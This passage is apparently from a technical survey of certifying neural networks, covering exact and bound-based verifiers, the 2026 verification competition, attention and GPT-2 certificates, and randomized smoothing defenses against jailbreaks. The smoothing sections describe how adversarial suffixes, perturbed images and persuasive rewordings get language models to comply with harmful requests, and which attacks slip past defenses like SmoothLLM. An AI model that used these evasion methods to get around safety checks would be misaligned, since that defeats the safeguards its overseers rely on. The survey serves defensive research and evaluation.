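Testing can't replace the proof. Even if each of the 784 pixels could take only its lowest or highest allowed value, there would be about $10^{236}$ images to try. An attack program can search for a counterexample, an image in the set that the network gets wrong, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a set that contains a counterexample. It is complete if, with enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

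### Exact methods

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, one of the first complete verifiers for ReLU networks. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. A ReLU network becomes such a system once every hidden neuron is fixed as on or off. Reluplex delays fixing them by letting a neuron's output temporarily disagree with its input and repairing the disagreements one by one. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when a neuron keeps needing repair.

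Reluplex was tested on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons. The original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

Mixed-integer programming gives the same decisions to general-purpose optimization software. Suppose a neuron's input $z$ can lie anywhere between $l<0$ and $u>0$. Its output $y$ then satisfies

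$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le z-l(1-a),$$

where the switch $a$ is either 0 or 1. With $a=1$ the constraints force $y=z$, and with $a=0$ they force $y=0$. The software then looks for the smallest possible margin. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019) used this approach to settle all 10,000 MNIST test images for one convolutional network at a radius of 0.1. They found counterexamples for 4.38% of the images and proved that there were none for the rest.

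Most complete verifiers now use branch and bound. The program first quickly computes a lower bound on the margin, and if the bound is positive, the proof is finished. Otherwise, it picks an undecided neuron, one that could be on or off within the allowed set, and splits the problem into those two cases. It computes a bound for each case and splits again where necessary.

With $n$ undecided neurons there can be $2^n$ cases, which is about a million for 20 neurons and $10^{18}$ for 60. Good bounds let the program discard most cases early, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which places it in a large family of problems with no known fast solution. One VNN-COMP benchmark illustrates the connection by converting logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables into ReLU networks, so that a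 counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

The number of undecided neurons depends on the radius as well as the network. If the pixels can barely change, most neurons stay on or stay off for every allowed image, so a network can have an enormous number of linear regions and still be easy to verify around one image.

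### Interval and linear bounds

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, ranges that the network's values cannot leave. The simplest version uses intervals. If each input $x_i$ lies between $\underline x_i$ and $\overline x_i$, the smallest possible input to neuron $k$ is

$$\underline z_k=b_k+\sum_i\big(\max(w_{ki},0)\,\underline x_i+\min(w_{ki},0)\,\overline x_i\big).$$

Swapping the two ends of each input's range gives the largest value. ReLU then replaces any negative end of the resulting range with zero, and the program moves on to the next layer. The whole process takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

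For example, take two inputs with $x_1$ between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between −0.1 and 0.1, and the margin

$$m=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-1.7.$$

Both neurons have inputs between 0.8 and 1.2, so ReLU doesn't change them. Interval propagation adds the two lower ends and gets 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.7 = −0.1, which is negative, so the method can't certify the example. But the first neuron reaches 0.8 only if $x_2$ is 0.1, and the second only if $x_2$ is −0.1. Interval bounds don't record that both neurons depend on the same $x_2$.

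Linear bound propagation keeps the formulas instead of just the ranges. Since both neurons are always on, the margin is

$$(x_1-x_2)+(x_1+x_2)-1.7=2x_1-1.7.$$

The smallest value of this is 1.8 − 1.7 = 0.1, which is the true minimum, so the certificate succeeds.

For an undecided neuron there is no single formula, so the program puts ReLU between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

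It then works backward from the margin and replaces each neuron with whichever line gives a valid lower bound. CROWN, a widely used verifier from 2018, works this way. A later version, α-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes $\alpha$ to make the final bound as tight as possible.

The gap between the lines can still be too wide. Suppose two neurons both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and the margin is the first minus the second plus 0.1. The true margin is always 0.1. The program uses the lower line for the first neuron and the upper line for the second, so even with the best slope, its lower bound on the margin is −0.4. Splitting at $x=0$ closes the gap, because both neurons equal $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero when $x$ is negative, which gives a margin of 0.1 in both cases. Branch and bound repeats such splits, which is why better bounds and more splitting can partly replace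 each other.

Zonotopes are another way to keep track of shared inputs. A zonotope describes a set by a centre and several directions, each with a coefficient between −1 and 1. The inputs in the first example become $x_1=1+0.1a$ and $x_2=0.1b$. The two neurons are then $1+0.1a-0.1b$ and $1+0.1a+0.1b$, and $b$ cancels when the program adds them. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how the verifier CORA uses zonotopes for nonlinear layers. It approximates the nonlinearity with a straight line and adds an interval large enough to cover the error. Each interval adds new directions, so the description grows with depth.

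### Training networks for certification

Researchers can also train a network so that the bounds work well on it. During training, the program computes worst-case scores $\hat z$, which combine the lower bound for the correct digit with the upper bounds for all the others. If $\mathrm{CE}$ is the usual classification loss and $y$ the correct digit, training reduces a mixture such as

$$(1-\kappa)\,\mathrm{CE}(z,y)+\kappa\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat z,y).$$

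The first term rewards accuracy on the original images, and the second rewards scores that remain correct under every allowed change.

Guaranteed error on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1 fell quickly in 2018. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proved that no attack could push the test error of a network with one hidden layer above 35%. Wong and Kolter used linear bounds to train a convolutional network with a guaranteed error below 5.8%. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues reduced this to 2.23% by training with plain interval bounds. At a radius of 0.3, a very visible change to the image, their guaranteed error was 8.05%.

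Surprisingly, the crudest bounds, intervals, gave the best result, partly because they take little compute, so researchers could train larger networks with them. Training also changes the weights until intervals lose little precision on that particular network. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes theorems showing that networks which intervals can verify can, in principle, closely approximate other functions. But the known construction is probably exponentially large, so the theorems don't show that such a network would be practical.

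The loss in accuracy was small on MNIST, where Gowal and colleagues' network at a radius of 0.1 still classified about 99% of the original images correctly. The loss is much larger on more varied images. The table shows recent networks from the VNN-COMP report, with the best certified accuracy in each setting. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the network is correct and a verifier has proved it robust.

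| Images and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes), 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

Networks with standard training classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so getting a guarantee at a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, means losing more than 30 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. On MNIST, a radius more than three times as large barely reduced accuracy. Digits are unusually easy to guarantee results for because their pixels are nearly all black or white, and a small change in brightness hardly affects the shape.

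Proving the guarantees can take a long time even after such training. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier α,β-CROWN exceeded its limit of 1,000 seconds per task on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks for these networks and their variants. For one wider CIFAR-10 network, it left more than 14% of the tasks unfinished.

### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP 2026. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 93.8%. An instance counts as solved if the tool either proves the property or finds a valid counterexample. The table gives its results on the largest networks, the transformer and text benchmarks, and ACAS Xu.

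| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Image generators for driving scenes | up to 68 million | 21 | 95.2% |
| Networks with a special lattice structure | up to 67 million | 32 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |

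Verification of ReLU networks has improved considerably. ACAS Xu properties that once took days to verify now have a time limit of 116 seconds, and three tools solved all of them. Verifiers can also handle VGG16, which has more parameters than GPT-2 Small, although some of its instances change only one pixel. The image generators have five inputs and the lattice networks have two, so they are much easier to verify than their size suggests.

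The sentence classifiers make up almost a third of all instances, and without them α,β-CROWN's overall share falls to 90.9%. Small fully connected networks can still be hard to verify. On a benchmark of networks with seven layers of 250 neurons, trained on MNIST and two other image datasets, α,β-CROWN solved 84.4% of instances with about 30 seconds for each.

The text benchmark verifies a small classifier, not a language model. A transformer called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a vector, which the benchmark's designers reduce to 30 numbers. A network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons then classifies that vector, for example to detect whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks whether this network correctly classifies every point in a box containing the vectors of several paraphrases. In 662 of the 1,080 instances, the network misclassifies some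 point in the box, but that point may not correspond to any sentence.

α,β-CROWN succeeded on 61.5% of the vision transformer instances, its lowest share on any of the 24 benchmarks, even though these networks are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG16. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The benchmark's designers replaced layer normalization with batch normalization to make verification easier. They also left out instances that a basic verifier could already prove, so 61.5% understates how often verification succeeds on these networks.

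Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. This result is hard to evaluate because the designers had also removed nearly all instances for which an attack found a counterexample. A faulty verifier that always reported "proved" would have done just as well. ACT gave 10 wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

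Even α,β-CROWN lost points for one answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A method can be mathematically sound while the software that implements it has bugs or rounding errors. The organizers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. New verifiers might appear quickly. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months using an AI coding tool, and it solved 3,108 instances with no penalties.

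### Why attention is harder

Attention multiplies queries by keys, and straight lines fit a product badly. If $q$ and $k$ both lie between −1 and 1, the best linear lower bounds on their product are

$$qk\ge q+k-1\qquad\text{and}\qquad qk\ge -q-k-1.$$

When $q$ and $k$ are both zero, both bounds give −1 although the product is 0. In GPT-2, each score is the sum of 64 such products divided by 8. If the bound on every product were off by 1, the bound on the score would be off by 8. After softmax, that could change a token's relative weight by a factor of almost 3,000.

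Softmax adds another difficulty because its weights must sum to one. Suppose a head attends to three tokens with values 0, 3 and 6, and each unnormalized weight $e^{s_j}$ can be between 1 and 2. Each attention weight then lies between 0.2 and 0.5. If a verifier bounds the weights separately, the lowest output comes from weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which give a lower bound of 1.8. But these weights add up to only 0.9. Requiring them to sum to one changes them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and raises the bound to 2.1. The true minimum is higher, at 2.25, because no allowed scores produce those weights.

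Shi and colleagues published an early verifier for transformers in 2020. They derived linear bounds for the products and softmax in attention, and tested them on small sentiment classifiers with up to three layers while changing the embeddings of one or two words. They also simplified layer normalization by leaving out the division by the standard deviation. In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues introduced DeepT, a verifier based on a new kind of zonotope, which certified radii up to 28 times larger on average. DeepT could also certify some sentences against every combination of listed synonyms, a change that users could type. Both verifiers worked on classifiers with a few possible answers.

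Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, removed one source of error. They proved that a verifier given only a separate range for each score can find the exact minimum of the head's output without searching every combination. The minimum occurs when every score is at one end of its range. The verifier sorts the tokens by value, gives the lowest-value tokens their highest possible scores and the rest their lowest, and only has to search for the cutoff between the two groups.

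The three-token example has four possible cutoffs, with outputs of 3, 2.25, 2.4 and 3, so the minimum is 2.25. For 20 tokens, the method checks 21 candidates instead of about a million. Rezazadeh and Davoodi combined this method with CROWN and tested it on small attention models that split MNIST images into patches and treat each patch as a token. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that each method certified.

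| Task | Tokens | Radius | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains on zeros and ones are large, and the method was 30 to 100 times faster than α-CROWN on selected models. But telling 0 from 1 is about the easiest task in MNIST. With all ten digits, nine margins have to stay positive, and even the improved verifier certified only about one image in eight at a radius of 0.02. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues certified nearly 98% of the ten-digit test set at five times that radius. They trained their network for certification, so attention isn't the only reason for the difference, but one in eight is still very low for a task that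 is almost linear.

Adding an MLP block and testing on Fashion-MNIST gave similar results. At a radius of 0.02, certified accuracy rose from 5.6% to 14.0%. In separate tests on synthetic attention problems, the certified share fell from 18.0% with 4 tokens to 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32. Longer inputs don't always make verification harder, since the MNIST models did better with 49 tokens than with 16. But the synthetic results are discouraging for prompts with thousands of tokens.

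Rezazadeh and Davoodi also proved that no method can get a tighter bound from the score ranges alone. A tighter bound has to use the connections between scores, or between a token's score and its value. A change to a token affects both how much attention it gets and what the head reads from it. If every change that raises the token's score also lowers its value, a verifier that treats the two separately will consider a high score together with a high value, which no input can produce.

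### One head of GPT-2

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, worked out when it is possible to compute the exact worst case for a single head. Let $s_j$ be the score of token $j$ and $h_j$ its value along some direction of interest, such as the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens. The head's output along this direction exceeds a number $\lambda$ exactly when

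$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)>0.$$

If the query stays fixed, each term depends on only one token. A program can therefore maximize each term separately and adjust $\lambda$ until the total is zero. This quickly gives the exact worst case and an input that produces it.

The same idea works for lists of substitutes, even when the query changes. If each of 10 tokens has 5 possible replacements, there are almost 10 million possible texts, but the program solves only five problems, one for each possible query token, and computes a few hundred scores.

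The problem becomes difficult when the query and another token can both vary continuously, because every term then depends on the query and the program can no longer maximize the terms separately. Ataei proved that the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens, if each coordinate of their vectors has its own range. The proof encodes max-cut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Whether a coordinate is at the top or bottom of its range determines which group a node belongs to.

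Approximation doesn't fully avoid this problem. When the score between the two tokens can move by between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time method can always get within 0.5% of the output's range, unless P = NP. A shift of 1.12 only triples one token's weight relative to another, so this isn't an extreme case. But the theorem is about the hardest heads, and a trained head may be much easier.

Ataei's bound for small changes keeps the products of attention weights and token changes as extra variables. Its error shrinks with the square of the radius. On every head of GPT-2 Small, it was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. This is an advance on a trained language model, but the bound is slow to compute. With a varying query and 13 tokens, the main calculation took a median of 382 seconds. At that rate, one question about each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads would take about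 15 hours.

A bound on one head also leaves most of the model unverified. The bound holds only if the head's input vectors stay within a chosen set. A changed prompt passes through five layers before it reaches a head in the sixth, and the proof doesn't show that the output of those layers stays in that set. The proof doesn't cover what later heads and MLP blocks do with the head's output either. Adding up the bounds for several heads wouldn't solve this, because each head's worst case might need a different input. Interval propagation had the same problem in the example with two neurons, where its bound allowed $x_2$ to be 0.1 and −0.1 at once.

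### From a head to the next token

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, used certificates to check a published explanation of GPT-2 Small. Earlier researchers had identified two first-layer heads that detect repeated names in sentences like the one about Bob and Ann. Zhang and colleagues asked whether each head would still attend most to the same token if every number in the embeddings changed slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.0005, they could certify one head on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one sentence.

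The less stable head had shown the expected attention on only 36 of the 60 unchanged sentences, while the other had shown it on all 60. Single inputs therefore already gave a strong hint of this difference, although the paper presents it as something they cannot reveal. The certificate adds a precise statement of how far the behaviour extends. At a radius of 0.002, it failed for both heads.

The bounds get looser with depth. The table shows how often each method could certify that a head's top token stays the same. The last column gives the share of cases in which a strong attack found no counterexample, and a sound verifier shouldn't certify more than that.

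| Model and layer | CROWN | Zhang and colleagues | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, first layer | 43.5% | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 Small, second layer | 0.2% | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 Medium, second layer | 0.8% | 41.1% | 90.9% |

Zhang and colleagues came close to the best possible result in the first layer but fell 30 percentage points short in the second, where CROWN certified almost nothing. On GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, the gap grew to 50 points even at half the radius, and each example took about 45 minutes of computation.

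They also tested whether the most likely next token from the whole of GPT-2 Small would stay the same at a radius of 0.002. They approximated all the layers with a single linear map around the original prompt, plus an error term, to avoid going through the layers one by one. They certified the prediction against the 19 or so other most likely tokens on 45 of 50 prompts, and against the full vocabulary on 20.

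These results are weaker than ordinary certificates because the error term is estimated from random samples, then doubled as a safety margin. The attacks found no counterexample among 450 combinations of input and radius, but a certificate must also rule out cases that nobody sampled. Zhang and colleagues also give a strict formula for the error. On a small four-layer transformer, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of the strict one, so a fully proved error term would be at least 75 times larger there and might make the bound useless.

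The radius is a more basic limitation because it is only 3% to 7% of the change needed to turn one token into its nearest neighbour. So even a perfect proof would cover no text except the original prompt, as in the invented example near the start.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead proves claims about a declared set of prompts. At GPT-2 scale, its formal result covers one task, closing quotation marks. But the proof applies to a circuit built and calibrated for that task, and the original model's own mechanisms remain alongside it. The guarantee covers only comparisons among a chosen set of candidate tokens, and the researchers found a counterexample outside the declared prompts.

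## Randomized smoothing: statistical guarantees for images and for prompts

Unlike bound propagation, which tracks ranges that usually get looser from layer to layer, randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It classifies many randomly altered copies of an input, takes a vote, and uses the size of the majority to show that no small change to the input can change the winning class. This works on networks of any size, but the proof is statistical, so it has a small chance of being wrong.

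### From noise to a radius

The standard version comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It starts with any classifier $f$ and adds random Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. The smoothed classifier $g$ answers with the class that $f$ chooses most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\,P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

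Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ chooses the top class for a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every image closer to $x$ than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.977)$ is about 2. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so the same distance can come from a large change in one pixel or small changes in many.

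With only two classes, the radius simplifies to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Suppose $f$ classifies 97.7% of the noisy copies as a 7. The copies form a cloud around the image, and changing the image shifts the whole cloud. In the worst case, $f$ has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, two standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. The cloud must then move by $2\sigma$ before half of the copies cross the boundary. With $\sigma=0.25$, this gives a certified radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be certified from the votes of $f$ alone.

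Nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a neural network, so the program estimates them. It classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely class, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. It assigns all the remaining probability to the second most likely class. If the lower bound isn't above one half, the program abstains.

The smoothed classifier labeled 49% of ImageNet test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Within that radius, one pixel can change by half of its brightness range, or a thousand pixels by about 1.6% each. The certified share fell to 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. More noise allows larger radii but destroys image detail, so ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at the noise level that worked best for a radius of 0.5 to 44% at the level that worked best for a radius of 3.

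Exact verifiers at the time had not gone beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Smoothing reached ImageNet because it only requires running the model. The number of noisy copies of the input doesn't depend on how many layers the network has or whether it uses ReLU, softmax or products of activations, so a network that takes twice as long to run takes twice as long to certify. With a 50-layer network, each certificate took 110 seconds.

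The certificate covers only the majority vote $g$. A tiny change to the image can still fool the original network $f$, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the vote as the answer. A vote over 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. The network also has to recognize noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to the training images.

### Keeping a random subset

Gaussian noise doesn't work on words, but smoothing can hide parts of a text instead. This method also began with images. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, kept a random set of pixels in each copy of an MNIST image and hid the rest. If someone alters only a few pixels, most copies contain none of the altered pixels, so the classifier's votes on those copies can't change.

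With 45 of the 784 pixels visible, the smoothed classifier got about 97% of the digits right, and for more than half of the images, no change to 8 pixels could alter the answer. With 5 visible pixels, accuracy was only about 32%. Levine and Feizi gave hidden pixels their own code, distinct from black, white and every shade of grey, and trained the network on images with hidden pixels. This settled how to represent a blank pixel, which had been a problem for saliency methods.

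The same argument applies to a prompt of $N$ tokens when each copy keeps a random $k$ of them. If an attacker replaces $r$ tokens, the chance that a copy contains none of the replacements is

$$u_r=\binom{N-r}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}.$$

If each copy keeps 5 of 20 tokens at random, a single changed token is missing from a copy with probability $\frac{15}{20}$, so $u_1=0.75$. Two changed tokens are both missing with probability $\frac{15}{20}\times\frac{14}{19}\approx0.553$.

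A copy without a changed token is identical to a copy of the original prompt and gets the same vote. The other copies make up a share $1-u_r$. In the worst case, all of them voted for the winner before the change and vote for the runner-up afterwards. The winner's share then falls by $1-u_r$ and the runner-up's rises by the same amount. The winner is safe if

$$p_A-(1-u_r)>p_B+(1-u_r),\qquad\text{or}\qquad p_A-p_B>2(1-u_r).$$

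The margin must therefore exceed twice the chance of seeing a changed token. In the example, that is 0.5 for one changed token, so the winner needs more than 75% of a two-way vote. For two tokens, the margin must exceed about 0.89, which takes almost 95% of the vote. For three, it must exceed 1.2, which is impossible. A prompt this short has only 15,504 possible subsets, so a program could run all of them and get an exact certificate instead of a statistical one.

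### A wrong formula for Llama 3

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, applied this idea to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The vote is on whether to refuse a request. Every copy keeps the system prompt and the chat formatting. The program hides other tokens by blocking attention to them, so the visible tokens keep their positions. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on prompts with missing tokens.

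Their theorem gives the condition for a certificate as

$$p_A-p_B>1-2u_r,$$

which is too weak by exactly 1. The proof correctly derives $2(1-u_r)$, but the theorem and the algorithm use the wrong expression. For 20 tokens with 5 kept, the printed thresholds are −0.5 and about −0.105 instead of 0.5 and 0.895. Suppose 60% of the copies vote to refuse and 40% to comply. The margin of 0.2 passes both printed thresholds, so the prompt gets a certificate for two changed tokens. But even one changed token appears in 25% of the copies and could reduce the vote for refusal from 60% to 35%.

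The table compares the reported radii with the largest radii the correct condition allows for a prompt of any length, even if the vote is unanimous. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

| Share of tokens kept | MMLU accuracy | Reported median radius | Correct maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 tokens | 6 tokens |
| 20% | 48.6% | 24 tokens | 3 tokens |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 tokens | 1 token |
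| 50% | 65.8% | 15 tokens | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 tokens | 0 |

Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the tokens, but no certificate is possible at that rate. The wrong formula doesn't fully explain their numbers. At 70%, with their 100,000 samples, the formula gives a radius of at most 7 tokens, yet they report an average radius of 14.6.

Their attack tests don't depend on the formula. At 70%, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. That is a useful result if it holds up, but it doesn't cover attacks they didn't try.

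The correct maximums also show why MNIST was a favourable place to start. Levine and Feizi's classifier still identified about 97% of the digits with 94% of each image hidden, whereas Llama 3 did only slightly better than guessing on MMLU with 90% of the tokens hidden. A system could protect its general ability by using the incomplete copies only to decide whether to refuse, and then answering from the full prompt. It would still have to make the refusal decision reliably from very incomplete requests.

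### SmoothLLM and its assumption

The best-known version for language models, *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), randomly changes characters instead of hiding tokens. Many automated jailbreaks add a string of odd-looking characters to a harmful request. For some kinds of random change, altering 10% of the characters in that string reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% on Llama 2 and Vicuna.

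SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A separate test labels each response as harmful or harmless. The system then returns a randomly chosen response that has the majority label.

The certificate relies on an assumption called $k$-instability: the attack fails whenever at least $k$ characters of the added string change, and works otherwise. Suppose the prompt has $m$ characters, $m_S$ of them in the added string, and the program changes $M$ characters in total. If every replacement differs from the original character, the chance that the attack fails on one copy is

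$$s=\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,m_S)}\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\bigg/\binom{m}{M}.$$

The denominator is $\binom{m}{M}$, the number of ways to choose which characters to change. Each term of the sum counts the choices that put exactly $i$ of them in the added string. With $n$ copies, the chance that at least half resist the attack is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil n/2\rceil}^{n}\binom nt s^t(1-s)^{n-t}.$$

SmoothLLM's guarantee is much weaker than the one for images. Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about the network, and their certificate covers every change within the radius, including changes nobody has thought of. SmoothLLM's certificate covers only attacks that fail in the assumed way, and a new attack might be designed not to fail that way.

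The assumption is also wrong for the attacks that researchers have measured. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested Llama 2 and Vicuna models with 7 billion parameters. Success rates fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, then levelled off above zero. For one attack on Llama 2, the fitted rate after $k$ changes was

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013,$$

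which gives 4.4% after six changes and never goes below 1.3%.

They therefore replace $k$-instability with a measured failure rate. After at least $k$ changes, the attack may still succeed with probability $\varepsilon$, which multiplies the old value of $s$ by $1-\varepsilon$. In their example, the added string makes up 100 of the prompt's 240 characters, and the program changes 24 of the 240. At least six changes land in the added string with probability 0.978, so with $\varepsilon=0.05$, $s$ is at least 0.929. A vote of ten copies then resists the attack more than 99.9% of the time.

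That last step needs more than an average success rate. If every attack string works on 5% of its altered copies, a vote stops nearly all of them. If instead 5% of the strings work on every copy and the rest never work, the average is still 5%, but the vote stops none of the strings that work. Kumarappan and Mehrotra define $\varepsilon$ for a single string but estimate it from success rates over many prompts, which can't distinguish these cases. Their approach is more realistic than the original, but it only predicts how well the defense will work against familiar attacks, and they acknowledge that users would need to remeasure the rate for each model and type of attack.

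### Images with a language model attached

Smoothing transfers more directly to models that take both an image and a text prompt. An attacker can alter the image so that the model complies with a harmful written request it would otherwise refuse. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept the text fixed and added Gaussian noise only to the image, so Cohen and colleagues' formula still applies.

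The formula needs a small number of classes, but a model can word a refusal in countless ways. Seferis and colleagues therefore used a second model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, to label each response from LLaVA 1.6 as harmful or harmless, and took the vote over these labels. They also describe a version that groups responses by meaning, and one for robots that choose from a fixed list of actions.

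With 100 noisy copies of each image, the average certified radius was about half the radius with 10,000 copies and about 60% of the radius with 1,000. These ratios are close to what the formula predicts for a unanimous vote, where the radius is about $1.5\sigma$ with 100 copies, $2.5\sigma$ with 1,000 and $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000. On four A100 GPUs, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38. At that rate, the 100,000 copies used for ImageNet would take more than an hour for each image-prompt pair.

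The average radius at 10,000 samples was similar to that of image classifiers, so both the method and the guarantee transferred. But the guarantee covers the judge's label, which is sometimes wrong. Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius remains valid for the true label if the judge is wrong less than half the time, but their proof assumes that the judge is equally likely to mislabel harmful and harmless responses. Suppose 60% of the noisy images lead to harmful responses and the judge misses 40% of those. Even if it never mislabels a harmless response, it labels 64% of all responses harmless, so the majority vote is wrong.

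### Which prompts should get the same answer?

Seferis and colleagues leave text for future work and call the choice of a noise distribution for prompts an open problem. Part of the difficulty is deciding what the certificate should guarantee. A small change in brightness almost never turns a 7 into another digit, so it makes sense to require the same answer for every image within a small radius. That requirement is harder to justify for prompts, because a small change can reverse a prompt's meaning and the correct answer may then change too.

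The prompts "How can I calm my neighbour's dog?" and "How can I poison my neighbour's dog?" differ by one token if each word is one token, but a model should answer the first and refuse the second. A correct certificate that covers one changed token would prove that the system makes the same decision on both, and so gets one of them wrong. Smoothing with random subsets of the tokens cannot avoid this problem. If each copy keeps a quarter of the tokens, "poison" is missing from three quarters of the copies, just as an attacker's word would be.

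Prompts with the same meaning can also be far apart in token distance. A harmful request that has been completely reworded or translated can fall outside any radius that smoothing could certify. Even adding one word at the beginning moves every later token to a new position. Cheng and colleagues' proof compares prompts position by position, so all those tokens count as changed, although they describe insertions as part of the threat. Images have a milder version of this problem, since shifting a digit two pixels to the left changes many pixels but not its meaning.

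Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that attacks that reword a request persuasively survived random character changes much better than attacks that add a fragile string. A reworded request, like an honest one, still makes sense with a few typing errors.

An alternative is to certify that a model's output stays the same when words in the prompt are replaced with synonyms from an approved list, as DeepT did for small sentiment classifiers. The guarantee then covers rewordings that keep the prompt's meaning, but someone has to write the list, and it covers only a tiny fraction of the ways to express a request.

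### Guarantees about one prompt's outputs

Other researchers avoid the problem of similar prompts by fixing the prompt and studying the range of possible responses. A language model usually samples each token from a probability distribution, so even a model that nearly always refuses a request may occasionally comply.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds on the probability of a harmful response. It treats the possible responses as a tree that branches at every token, where the probability of a partial response is the product of the probabilities along its path. If a program finds two separate harmful branches with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.0005, the total probability of harm is at least 0.0025, whatever the rest of the tree contains.

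The program can't search the whole tree, so it uses activations to guess which branches are harmful. It takes the difference between the average activations for 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, much like a steering vector, and explores branches whose activations point in that direction. If the direction is misleading, the program finds fewer harmful branches and the bound is weaker. The bound is still correct, though, so an interpretability method can contribute to a proof without being faithful to the model.

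In experiments on Phi-4 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the lower bounds ranged from zero to about one in a million, with some as small as $10^{-34}$. Ordinary sampling gave upper bounds between 0.038 and 0.284, with 95% confidence. For one prompt and setting, the true probability could therefore be anywhere from about 0.0000004 to 0.052, an upper bound more than 100,000 times the lower one.

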